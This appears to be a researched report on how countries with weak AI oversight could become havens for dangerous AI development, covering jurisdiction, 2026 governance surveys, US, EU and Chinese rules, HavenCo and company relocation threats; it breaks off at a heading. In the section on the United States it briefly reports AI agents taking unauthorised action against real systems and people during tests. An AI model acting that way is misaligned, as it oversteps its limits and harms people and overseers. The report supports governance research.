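# Countries with weak AI oversight as havens for dangerous AI development and misuse

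## What a regulatory haven for AI is

A regulatory haven for artificial intelligence (AI) is a country or territory where an AI activity restricted elsewhere can go on with little oversight because rules are missing, unenforced or deliberately lax. The term follows "tax haven". Rich people hold assets through companies in the Cayman Islands, and shipowners register vessels in Panama or Liberia, to avoid stricter rules at home. The comparison applies to AI because governments regulate it country by country, while models, data and computing services cross borders over the internet. The European Union adopted its AI Act, a general law on AI systems, in 2024, and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Many governments have passed no law aimed at AI.

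In December 2024, Shigeo Yamada, then Japan's ambassador to the United States, warned a Washington conference that gaps in one country's rules could allow unregulated development in another, "creating what we call AI safe havens" (Combs, *Will AI safe havens undermine global stability?*). He named no country, and much of the writing on havens is similarly hypothetical.

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how an activity takes place so that a lighter set of rules applies. Regulatory flight means relocating a company or its work to escape rules. A company can practise arbitrage without flight, as when a Chinese developer rents chips in a Southeast Asian data centre but keeps its engineers at home.

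### Absent rules, unenforced rules and deliberate shelter

The simplest haven is a country that has never passed a law on the activity, whether or not its government meant to create one. General laws on fraud or data protection usually still apply, so "no rules" tends to mean no rules written for AI.

Unenforced rules are harder to spot from outside because the laws look complete on paper. Peru has two AI laws that echo the European approach and seventeen further bills, but analysts warn that the state lacks the oversight capacity to enforce them, according to *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes the same concern among critics of copying European law, who object that such rules may assume an enforcement capacity that poorer countries do not have.

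In a deliberate shelter, the government knows what it is tolerating and is lenient to attract business. Clear AI examples are scarce. *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?*, an advocacy newsletter from Human Progress, lists the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador among four countries positioning themselves as "safe harbors". The Emirates offer corporate tax of zero to nine percent and fast company formation in free zones, while El Salvador charges technology companies no tax on income, capital gains or imports. These tax breaks lower firms' costs, but a country becomes a regulatory haven only when it also lets firms do what other states forbid.

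A country without rules needs a law, and a country that cannot enforce its law needs trained staff and money. Neither remedy helps when a government deliberately shelters dangerous AI activity. Other states then have to put pressure on that government or find a way to act against the activity themselves.

### What can move: training, services and crime

In training, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to fit large amounts of data. The most capable models require so much compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres, that few sites can train them. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) cites an estimate that only about 325 to 1,400 data centres worldwide were then large enough, at 10 megawatts or more, to host an AI supercomputer. But the finished model is a file that its owner can copy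 to another country.

Running a service means keeping the model on servers and answering users' requests. This takes far less hardware per model than training did, but the operator also needs customers and usually a way for them to pay. The customers' own government can put pressure on the service through either one.

Criminal use of AI requires the least from a host country. Fraudsters can use a commercial service from abroad or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Weak local policing protects them, so a country could have an excellent AI statute and still shelter them.

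### Four legal hooks

A state that wants to act against any of this needs a legal basis for claiming authority over the conduct. The oldest basis is territory. For example, Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the law to "deployers", organisations that use AI systems in their work, if they are established or located in the Union.

A country's laws can apply to its people and companies abroad. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls, issued guidance on chips used to train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. According to *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025), a note by the law firm WilmerHale, the licence restrictions also apply to US persons who knowingly provide "any 'support'" for such work, including by contract or employment. They can therefore apply to an American engineer working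 in a foreign data centre.

A state has authority over acts abroad that affect its people. South Korea's law covers activities abroad that have an impact on the Korean market or on users in Korea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025). The last ground for authority is sale in the state's market. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based.

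A law that covers foreign companies still needs someone the regulator can contact. Korea requires some foreign companies without a local office to appoint a domestic representative. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists the thresholds as prior-year revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI-service revenue of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million), or a million average daily users in Korea. A small operator abroad falls below all three, so it doesn't have to appoint one. The ministry in charge is also generally deferring fines for at least the law's first year, except where serious social harm occurs.

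How easily a developer can avoid a rule depends on which activity triggers it. If a state requires safety tests before any large training run inside its borders, a developer can rent compute in a neighbouring country, train there and bring the model file home without moving its staff or customers. Distance is not much of an obstacle, because training, unlike answering users, does not depend on quick communication with the public. If the state instead requires the tests for any model sold to its residents, moving the training run does not help, and the developer can avoid the tests only by giving up those customers.

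Customers rarely move abroad to escape regulation. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, note that EU residents do not emigrate to eat more cheaply when restaurant prices rise. Business buyers are somewhat more mobile, since a hedge fund can shift its assets to another market. By contrast, Siegmann and Anderljung expected that research and development would probably move out of Europe if the AI Act regulated it directly.

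European legislators applied this reasoning to copyright. Recital 106 of the AI Act calls on anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever the model was trained, so that no provider gains an advantage from lower standards elsewhere. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes the purpose as preventing regulatory arbitrage. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not impose duties themselves. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* also notes that the explicit reach abroad concerns the copyright policy, which is separate from the duty to publish a summary of training data.

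Rules tied to sale also leave a gap. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer who trains a dangerous model and never offers it in Europe may have no obligations under the Act, although it does cover foreign systems whose output people use in the Union. Staying out of the European market means lost revenue for a company but not for a fraud gang.

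### The case that havens will matter

In 2023, Brian Nussbaum, a security scholar at the University at Albany and former intelligence analyst, compared AI havens with offshore finance. His *Offshore* describes a hypothetical firm that wants to swing an election in a neighbouring country with machine-written misinformation and sell the content to one of the parties. Its home country forbids this, so a holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm, licensed from a firm in Ireland, on training data bought in a country with minimal privacy protection. The computing takes place in a leased data centre in Brazil, and the profits go to a shell company in Guernsey.

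The arrangement is meant to keep any single government from seeing all of it. Each part may be lawful, or at least unremarkable, in the country where it takes place. Nussbaum adds that illicit AI, like illicit money, moves almost instantly and is hard to find or seize across borders, so investigators need cooperation from several states at once. Ships are huge and easy to track, yet owners still register them under "flags of convenience" in a few small countries to avoid costly safety, tax and labour rules. He reasons that software will be even harder to regulate. He expects havens to form within federations too, and points to Delaware for incorporation and South Dakota for trusts.

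The chain is an invented example, and the country holding the election can still claim authority over it because the misinformation has to reach that country's voters. But the country has no way to find the owner behind the Bermuda link in the chain and bring him to court. Shipping offers a partial answer that Nussbaum leaves aside, since countries inspect foreign-flagged ships that call at their ports. This is another form of the market hook, and it works because ships must dock somewhere.

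He concedes that in 2023 the best systems belonged to large firms with much to lose, and that such firms were already adjusting to regulators, as when OpenAI temporarily withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. His forecast depends on models becoming smaller and cheaper and reaching people who face fewer constraints. He suggests borrowing methods from the fight against money laundering: making technology companies check their customers, setting up cross-border task forces, and relying on whistleblowers and journalists. He doubts these methods will work very well, because they have not stopped money laundering.

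Abungu and colleagues make a different argument, about where AI development takes place. They are concerned about future systems that outperform the best humans at high-level tasks, can plan, understand their strategic position, and might pursue goals at odds with human values. Most proposals for governing such systems looked only at the United States, China and Europe, but Abungu and colleagues argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could matter too, through three kinds of work.

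Abungu and colleagues first consider whether such countries could host AI training. By 2023 India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, and the strongest, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data-centre capacity there over ten years. Land is cheaper in poorer countries, and their governments are more likely to offer large incentives because they are eager for investment. However, the practice at the time was to train models close to home, and OpenAI appears to have trained GPT-3 in Ohio and GPT-4 in Iowa. Abungu and colleagues argue that models can be trained far away, and that demands to keep data within national borders might push training abroad. They also assume that a country like India would keep its access to the best chips, which depends on US government decisions.

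In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train it to prefer the better ones. Much of this labelling happens in poorer countries. Sama, a San Francisco firm working for OpenAI, reportedly paid labellers in Kenya about $13 to $16 a day. The paper suggests that these countries raise minimum wages and taxes on the work to make powerful models more expensive to build. This is its weakest proposal. As the paper notes, rich companies might simply pay, and AI-generated feedback could replace the workers. Developers also use the method to make models less harmful, so a tax on it would fall partly on safety work.

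The last is the alteration of open models, which doesn't require a giant data centre or a workforce. Abungu and colleagues cite QLoRA, a technique that cut the memory needed to adapt a model with 65 billion parameters from more than 780 gigabytes to about 48, few enough for a single processor. Altering a model may remove its safeguards, and with memory needs this low, somebody could do that in almost any country. This part of the argument has therefore held up best.

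*The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 United Nations University essay by its rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, describes three layers of governance that change at different speeds: international principles without legal force, national laws, and technical standards, which industry updates fastest. Where these layers do not fit together, a developer who finds one country's safety audits burdensome may move the work to a country with laxer rules. Developers who avoid safety rules then gain a competitive advantage over careful ones.

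Marwala offers no case of a developer that has moved. He observes that large multinationals can afford lawyers for dozens of legal regimes, while start-ups often cannot. This slightly weakens the fear of havens, because the companies best able to build the most dangerous models have the least need to escape compliance costs. He proposes making havens unprofitable. Countries would recognise one another's core safety standards, and to enter a market a developer would need a "governance passport", an auditable record of how it trained and tested a model.

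### Race to the bottom or Brussels effect

If companies do respond to lax rules, countries may weaken their rules in turn to attract or keep business, a process called a race to the bottom. In AI, the race also has a strategic version, in which each state drops safeguards for fear that a rival will pull ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a belief, widespread among policymakers since 2022, that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through AI dominance.

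Europe has moved some way in this direction. The Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* reported that a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* attributes the retreat to worries about competitiveness and to American pressure. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had tied relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to further cuts in Europe's digital rules. Competition did weaken Europe's rules, but the pressure came from the world's largest AI power, and small havens played no visible part.

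Large markets may instead pull standards up, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules to their products worldwide because one version is cheaper than two, and de jure when other governments copy the rules. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022 that both would happen for parts of the EU's AI Act. They argue that the effect is stronger when the market is large, the regulator is competent and separate versions are expensive to maintain, and weaker when buyers or firms can easily leave.

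So far the AI Act has had less influence than the GDPR, Europe's 2016 data protection law. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers of language models still used GDPR terms in their privacy policies, while only Mistral, a European company, explicitly mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document. Besides Peru, CEPA found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, gives reasons to expect this. The risks of AI are far less settled than those of data privacy, and the Act is procedural and open-ended, so other governments have no finished template to copy. He expects regulators to borrow selectively from one another.

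A weak Brussels effect does not by itself make havens attractive. A company based in a haven must still follow EU rules for what it sells in the EU, whether or not it extends them to the rest of the world. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that strict rules with a long reach also have a drawback, because governments trade off the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation. He thinks this may lead like-minded countries to form clubs and harmonise their rules, though conflicting interests will make that harder.

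### What happened with pollution

Economists have studied a similar fear for decades, that polluting industries would move to countries with weak environmental law. *Trade, Growth, and the Environment* (2004), a review by Brian Copeland and Scott Taylor, found good evidence that stricter rules, other things being equal, discourage dirty production at home and affect where plants and trade go. It found little evidence that freer trade sends dirty industry as a whole to countries with lax rules, because other costs, such as capital, usually matter more. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, found that environmental rules had real but small effects on trade, jobs and plant location, mainly in energy-intensive sectors.

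Siegmann and Anderljung guess that manufacturers facing AI rules would follow a similar pattern, with compliance costs affecting where they build new factories more than whether they move existing ones. A new data centre resembles a factory in this respect because it needs land and power for years. But a developer can rent compute in another country for a few months without building anything there, so the pollution studies probably understate how readily training could move. The studies also do not cover criminals, who do not appear in the statistics on plant location.

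### Oversight capacity and building capacity

Whether a country becomes a haven depends partly on its oversight capacity, which is the state's ability to detect, test and act on AI systems. Oversight capacity consists of expert staff, bodies that evaluate models, legal powers, police and courts. It is different from building capacity, which is a country's ability to develop and run AI with its own data centres, data, skills and models. Public financing, which means grants, loans, guarantees or subsidised compute from governments or international bodies, can pay for either.

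Funding computing power does not by itself provide oversight. India's AIRAWAT supercomputer, for example, did not come with inspectors. Abungu and colleagues want states to attach conditions to the use of such machines. Anyone training a large model on a government supercomputer would report the run and pause it if worrying capabilities appeared. Companies that run private data centres or sell cloud services from them would check who their customers were, and officials would make random inspections. These measures need staff who can read a training report and recognise a dangerous result. Marwala suggests that countries short of such staff adopt international technical standards rather than design their own regime, but someone in the country would still have to check that companies meet the standards.

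## How far national AI rules and regulators differ in 2026

Two surveys from the second half of 2026 compare what governments have put in place for the most capable AI models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers places that host no frontier developer, meaning no company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. It sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) during training. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere build general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, but outside estimates put both companies below that threshold.

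### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

The sample covers the European Union and nineteen states or territories, including Japan, Switzerland, Taiwan, Brazil, Kenya and Peru. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched legal databases, official gazettes and regulators' websites and found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that address general-purpose AI. They coded each provision from the original text and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction. If a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding.

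Researchers looked for four kinds of provision in twenty jurisdictions: duties to assess risks to a whole sector or society, tests and audits, prohibitions together with ways of detecting breaches, and duties to report serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of these areas, and eleven cover all four. Only 22 percent of the 382 provisions are legally binding, and more than half of the binding ones are in the EU and Brazil. Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa have no binding instrument that covers general-purpose AI. The researchers found no relevant provision of any kind in South Africa, where the government withdrew the only candidate, a draft national AI policy, in April 2026.

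Binding rules are rarest for testing. Of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, 6 are binding and 90 provide for self-assessment. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but the detailed findings include Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a second binding provision that applies to them. Even counting South Korea, only 2 of the 20 jurisdictions legally require developers to have their models evaluated.

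Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use of AI, such as making sexual images of children, and 24 forbid a capability. A regulator can test for a capability before a model's release, but can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it. More than half of the prohibitions don't indicate who would notice a breach. Schwab and colleagues found only one prohibition on helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive hacking capability, but they excluded defence and national security law, which may contain some such rules.

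About four in five of the 144 regulatory institutions in the data existed before they took on AI. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but companies choose which models to submit, and the institute cannot order them to change anything.

The twenty jurisdictions were chosen deliberately, so the percentages do not describe the whole world. The categories are based partly on the EU AI Act, which helps to explain why the EU scores best. The count has one record per section of a document, so it measures how much text a government has written, and a long guideline can produce more records than a short statute.

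The survey also cannot show what happens in practice. It records a regulator's formal powers but not its staff, budget or technical skill, or whether companies file reports and anyone reads them. It can therefore make oversight look weaker or stronger than it is. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan is probably stricter than its lack of binding law suggests. In Chile, chatbots on commercial sites began identifying themselves as AI after the consumer agency issued a non-binding recommendation. Korea's oversight is weaker than it looks on paper, because its law is binding but the ministry is mostly deferring fines.

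### Twenty-four countries in five tiers

The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) in November. Its coverage includes the United States and China. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the programme behind the report, and its writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference's staff. Corporate contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent.

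The researchers used public documents to answer up to 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers, S, A, B, C or D from highest to lowest, on each of 22 indicators. The report counts S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". Information on laws and institutions runs to 31 August 2026, and records of actions such as fines or emergency exercises go back to January 2024.

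The indicator for laws and policies places countries in tiers from S to D. To reach S, a country needs a general AI law with obligations, mandatory duties for general-purpose or similar models, rules on AI-generated content, a national strategy, ethical principles and at least one regulatory decision against a specific product. Tier A requires one item from a list of laws and rules, plus one decision or investigation concerning a product. The list includes pending bills and state or provincial rules, so a country with a pending bill and one open investigation could reach tier A. A country with a rule but no regulatory action gets B, one with only a strategy and ethical principles gets C, and the rest get D.

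For each of the report's six dimensions, the table shows the share of gradings in tier S or A and the indicator on which the fewest countries reached those tiers.

| Dimension | Share in tier S or A | Weakest indicator | Countries in S or A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Government's own resources and capacity to implement rules | 7 of 24 |
| Risk monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registers of AI systems, activity audits and anomaly detection | 6 of 24 |
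| Cooperation and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting of incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Risk mitigation and control over deployment | 5 of 24 |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Oversight of data, supply chains and open-source models | 5 of 24 |

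Two of these weaknesses are directly relevant to havens. Only five countries have stable arrangements for supply chains and open-source models, although models that anyone can download are the easiest to use without a regulator noticing. Only seven do well on warning other countries about risks and practising joint responses. Without this cooperation, a government may not learn that an operation in a neighbouring country is targeting its citizens.

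The World Internet Conference report comes closer to measuring enforcement than Schwab and colleagues do, because some of its indicators require evidence that a regulator has acted. But researchers can't tell from one recorded penalty how many violations went unnoticed. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a government may look more or less prepared than it is depending on how much it publishes.

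The study gives no country an overall score or ranking, which avoids the awkwardness of a mostly Chinese team ranking China against the United States. The choice of questions still matters, because several are about whether a state requires registration, filing or approval of AI systems. These questions suit Chinese regulation much as the other survey's categories suit the EU.

### The United States: executive power and three bills

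The US Congress has passed no statute regulating frontier AI developers. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and focuses on measures such as internal and external safety audits.

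His administration has nevertheless intervened repeatedly, often with powers designed for something else. In June an executive order asked developers for early access to their models so that officials could examine them. In July Rep. Lieu's office said that the Commerce Department had used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that in October the White House created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence. The force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

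American developers may therefore face more control in practice than statutes require, but that control depends on who is president. The government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had no formal authorisation from Congress as of June, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the commerce secretary renamed it in 2025.

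Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States*. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The federal government has resisted such laws. In Utah, a frontier AI bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

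In early December 2026, the US Congress was considering three major frontier AI bills. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Of the three proposals, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues see as putting the administration's current practice into law. Both would rely on independent organisations to check the models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one with a Republican backer, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies.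 These evaluators would test models against government safety standards, even before internal use. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, and most other measures after 18 months.

The definitions in these bills affect how easily a developer could avoid them. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that moved a training run abroad would still seem to be covered as long as it kept doing business in the United States.

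Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January. They will have at least 259 House seats to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump can still veto bills, and he has objected to measures that might slow the industry.

### China and the European Union

China regulates AI through a series of targeted rules rather than one general law. The World Internet Conference report lists 2023 measures on generative AI services, 2025 measures on labels for AI-generated content and April 2026 measures on services that imitate human interaction. It also lists official policy from May 2026 on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human intervention. These rules are strictest for services that reach the public. Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts companies and research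 institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model for internal use without falling under those measures, although other Chinese laws on data and security still apply.

The EU has the most demanding law of the three. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, wherever the developer trained the model. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, a tenth of the threshold in the American bill. Providers of such models must run adversarial tests, trying to make the model misbehave, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The office can investigate and fine them.

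The EU has postponed its high-risk duties, which cover AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, to December 2027, but these model duties remain in force. They still have weaknesses. Schwab and colleagues point out that the Act does not require outside testers and that the detailed code of practice binds only companies that sign it. They also discuss the analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. Europe's delays and American pressure on its digital rules give his view some support, but they do not show that the AI Office would back down in a particular case.

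### Is weak oversight a problem of poor countries?

The World Internet Conference figures partly support the common picture of a regulatory haven as a poor country with a weak state. The thirteen high-income countries are better prepared overall than the others, especially in safety research, evaluation, specialised bodies and compliance. Specialist testers are expensive, and poorer governments may need outside money to employ them. But the eight upper-middle-income countries are about as well prepared as the three poorer ones, Egypt, Ethiopia and India. Three countries are too few to say much about poor countries in general, and India is hardly typical of them. Schwab and colleagues found more provisions on incident reporting in India than anywhere else outside the EU.

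A country's wealth does not reliably predict whether it has passed binding AI law. Schwab and colleagues found no binding law on general-purpose AI in seven jurisdictions, four of which the World Bank classes as high-income: Japan, Israel, Switzerland and Chile. Switzerland has only one relevant instrument, and an expert reviewer explained that the country relies on the reach of the EU's AI Act. Kenya has provisions in all four areas, and its AI bill, which parliament has not passed, contains some of the strictest wording in the sample. Brazil, also poorer than Switzerland, has binding rules on AI in its courts and elections.

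The United States is the largest exception to the common picture of a country with weak AI oversight. American companies train many of the world's most capable models, and failures in those models can affect people everywhere. Schwab and colleagues cite July 2026 accounts by the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. The US also has courts, investigators and technical experts that few poor countries can match, and its government has already stopped models from operating. Its oversight is weak because no federal statute requires developers to show that their models are safe, not because the government lacks the means to act.

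### Why missing rules are not enough

Schwab and colleagues found no provision on general-purpose AI in South Africa, but that alone does not make the country a haven for dangerous AI development. A company that wanted to train a dangerous frontier model there would still need a very large number of advanced chips, a reliable power supply and engineers able to run the training. A country with strict rules and those resources is a more likely site for such a project than one with neither, at least if the developer thinks it can hide the work.

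The United Arab Emirates comes closer to meeting the conditions. It is rich, welcomes foreign companies and is building very large data centres. Schwab and colleagues found only two binding provisions on general-purpose AI there, both in the data protection rules of a Dubai financial free zone. However, the Emirates' non-binding ethical guidelines contain most of the prohibitions on loss of control over AI in the sample, and in June 2026 the government created a federal AI authority with enforcement powers. The data centres also depend on American chips, which gives the US government some influence over what happens there. These facts make the Emirates a plausible place for regulatory arbitrage, but they are not evidence that a developer has used it to escape a safety rule.

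Criminals need little of this because they can rent AI tools from abroad. Besides lenient police, a fraud gang needs workers who can run the operation and a way to move the money, and neither depends on whether the country has an AI law.

The two surveys are of limited help in finding havens. Neither covers Malaysia, a major site for data centres that foreign companies rent, or Cambodia and Myanmar, where many scam compounds operate. The World Internet Conference team chose its countries partly by how much public information was available, which tends to exclude countries whose officials publish least.

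## Could a leading AI company move to a country with laxer rules?

In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs tried to set up a regulatory haven for data in the North Sea. Their company, HavenCo, put servers on Sealand, a former British anti-aircraft platform from the Second World War, seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied it in the 1960s and declared it a sovereign principality. HavenCo offered to host material that other countries banned and to keep its customers' records out of reach of foreign courts.

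The legal scholar Grimmelmann traced HavenCo's history in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012). The founders first considered the Caribbean island of Anguilla, but gambling and pornography were illegal there and a court could close a company down. They forecast that a Sealand business could earn as much as $65 million in revenue by the end of its third year. In practice, HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Its fibre-optic supplier went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which cut the service for two months. The satellite link HavenCo used instead carried about as much data as a good home connection of the time.

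HavenCo ended because of a conflict with its host, the Bates family, and was never shut down by Britain. It had promised the family large scheduled cash payments that its small income could not cover. In 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur asked to stream films from the platform. The family refused, fearing that the United States would push Britain to put pressure on Sealand. Ryan Lackey, the co-founder who had stayed on, later complained that HavenCo faced more restrictions than an American internet provider. In November 2002 the family took over the company under an agreement that, according to Lackey, it broke within days. Roy's son Michael Bates disputes this account.

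Lackey had no independent court on Sealand to turn to. Grimmelmann therefore argues that HavenCo failed from too little law rather than too much. Its founders had rejected the authority of established states, which left them with no protection from the family that ruled Sealand, whose authority they had accepted. Bad management and the dot-com crash would have hurt the company anywhere, so the lack of law explains only part of its failure.

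A frontier developer looking for a haven would have far more to lose. It would need a host rich enough to power its data centres, strong enough to resist foreign pressure and reliable enough not to seize the business. After the US government restricted two AI models in June 2026, CounterPunch's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech, AI Firms Should Move* (2026) urged AI companies to seek governments that would offer "non-interference pledges" in return for investment and a reasonable tax rate. HavenCo's similar arrangement with Sealand lasted about two years.

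### OpenAI's threat to leave Europe

On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that the company could "cease operating" in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*. The next day Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, accused him of attempting "blackmail", according to Malay Mail (2023). Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said that systems that could not meet basic safety and transparency requirements were not fit for the European market. On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, DW reported.

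OpenAI had threatened to stop selling in Europe, not to move its headquarters, which would have stayed in California. The Decoder (2023) put the market OpenAI would have lost to Google at more than 500 million customers, somewhat more than the EU's population. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and OpenAI went on selling ChatGPT there.

In June 2023, Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* cited documents showing that OpenAI had sought weaker rules while publicly calling for stronger ones. The quick reversal and the lobbying both suggest that Altman's warning was a negotiating position.

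### Later warnings

By 2025 companies were warning more often about where they would build and train models, and Abiri collects several examples. OpenAI told the US government that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive development to countries with little oversight. It told a British consultation on copyright that companies choose where to train based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost and ease of compliance. Anthropic warned the US government that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas", but this concerned the supply of electricity to data centres, not safety rules.

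In a survey by Tech Nation, a British organisation for start-ups, 43 percent of founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters out of the UK. Tech Nation linked this to shortages of specialist staff and of capital for growing companies, and AI regulation was not the main complaint.

None of the leading American developers has since moved its headquarters abroad, though Anthropic had more reason than most to consider it. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not accept the Pentagon's contract terms. It wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Some commentators speculated that it might leave the country, and London's mayor offered to help it expand there, according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*. In April it announced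 new London offices for 800 people (Shehadi 2026, *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute*), but it kept its base in San Francisco. Even a complete move would have been an odd case of regulatory flight, because Anthropic was resisting pressure to loosen its own limits on how customers use AI.

### Colorado's AI law

Companies can move freely between American states, so state laws are an easier test of whether AI rules drive them away. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on "high-risk" AI systems, those used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. It required developers to disclose information and reduce risks, and was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. More than 300 business leaders argued that the state's regulations were pushing companies out. A chamber of commerce report counted 98 companies that had moved jobs out of Colorado or decided against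 a site there since 2019, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026).

That figure is weak evidence about the AI law's effect, because the count starts five years before the law passed and includes companies that were never in Colorado. Business leaders were also unhappy about paid sick leave, rules on disclosing wages and stricter environmental reviews. Governor Jared Polis replied that "far more" companies were arriving than leaving, but a count of losses alone can't confirm or refute that.

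Palantir, a data-analysis company, is the best individual example. It moved from California to Denver in 2020 and then to Miami in early 2026, and it listed Colorado's coming AI law as a possible burden in its securities filings. Companies list many possible burdens in such filings, so this does not establish that the law caused the move. The head of Boom Supersonic, an aircraft maker, also told reporters "We might leave."

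Moving out of Colorado may not have freed a company from the law. Elon Musk's xAI is based elsewhere, yet it sued in April 2026 to block the law, as Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's xAI sues US' Colorado over state's new AI law* reported. It would have had little reason to sue if the law did not apply to companies based outside the state. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. By early May, Colorado legislators had introduced a bill to replace the law with a narrower one that would start later and give businesses time to correct violations. There is little evidence that AI companies left because of the law, but their complaints and lawsuits had already led its sponsors to revise it.

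### The argument that US companies cannot leave

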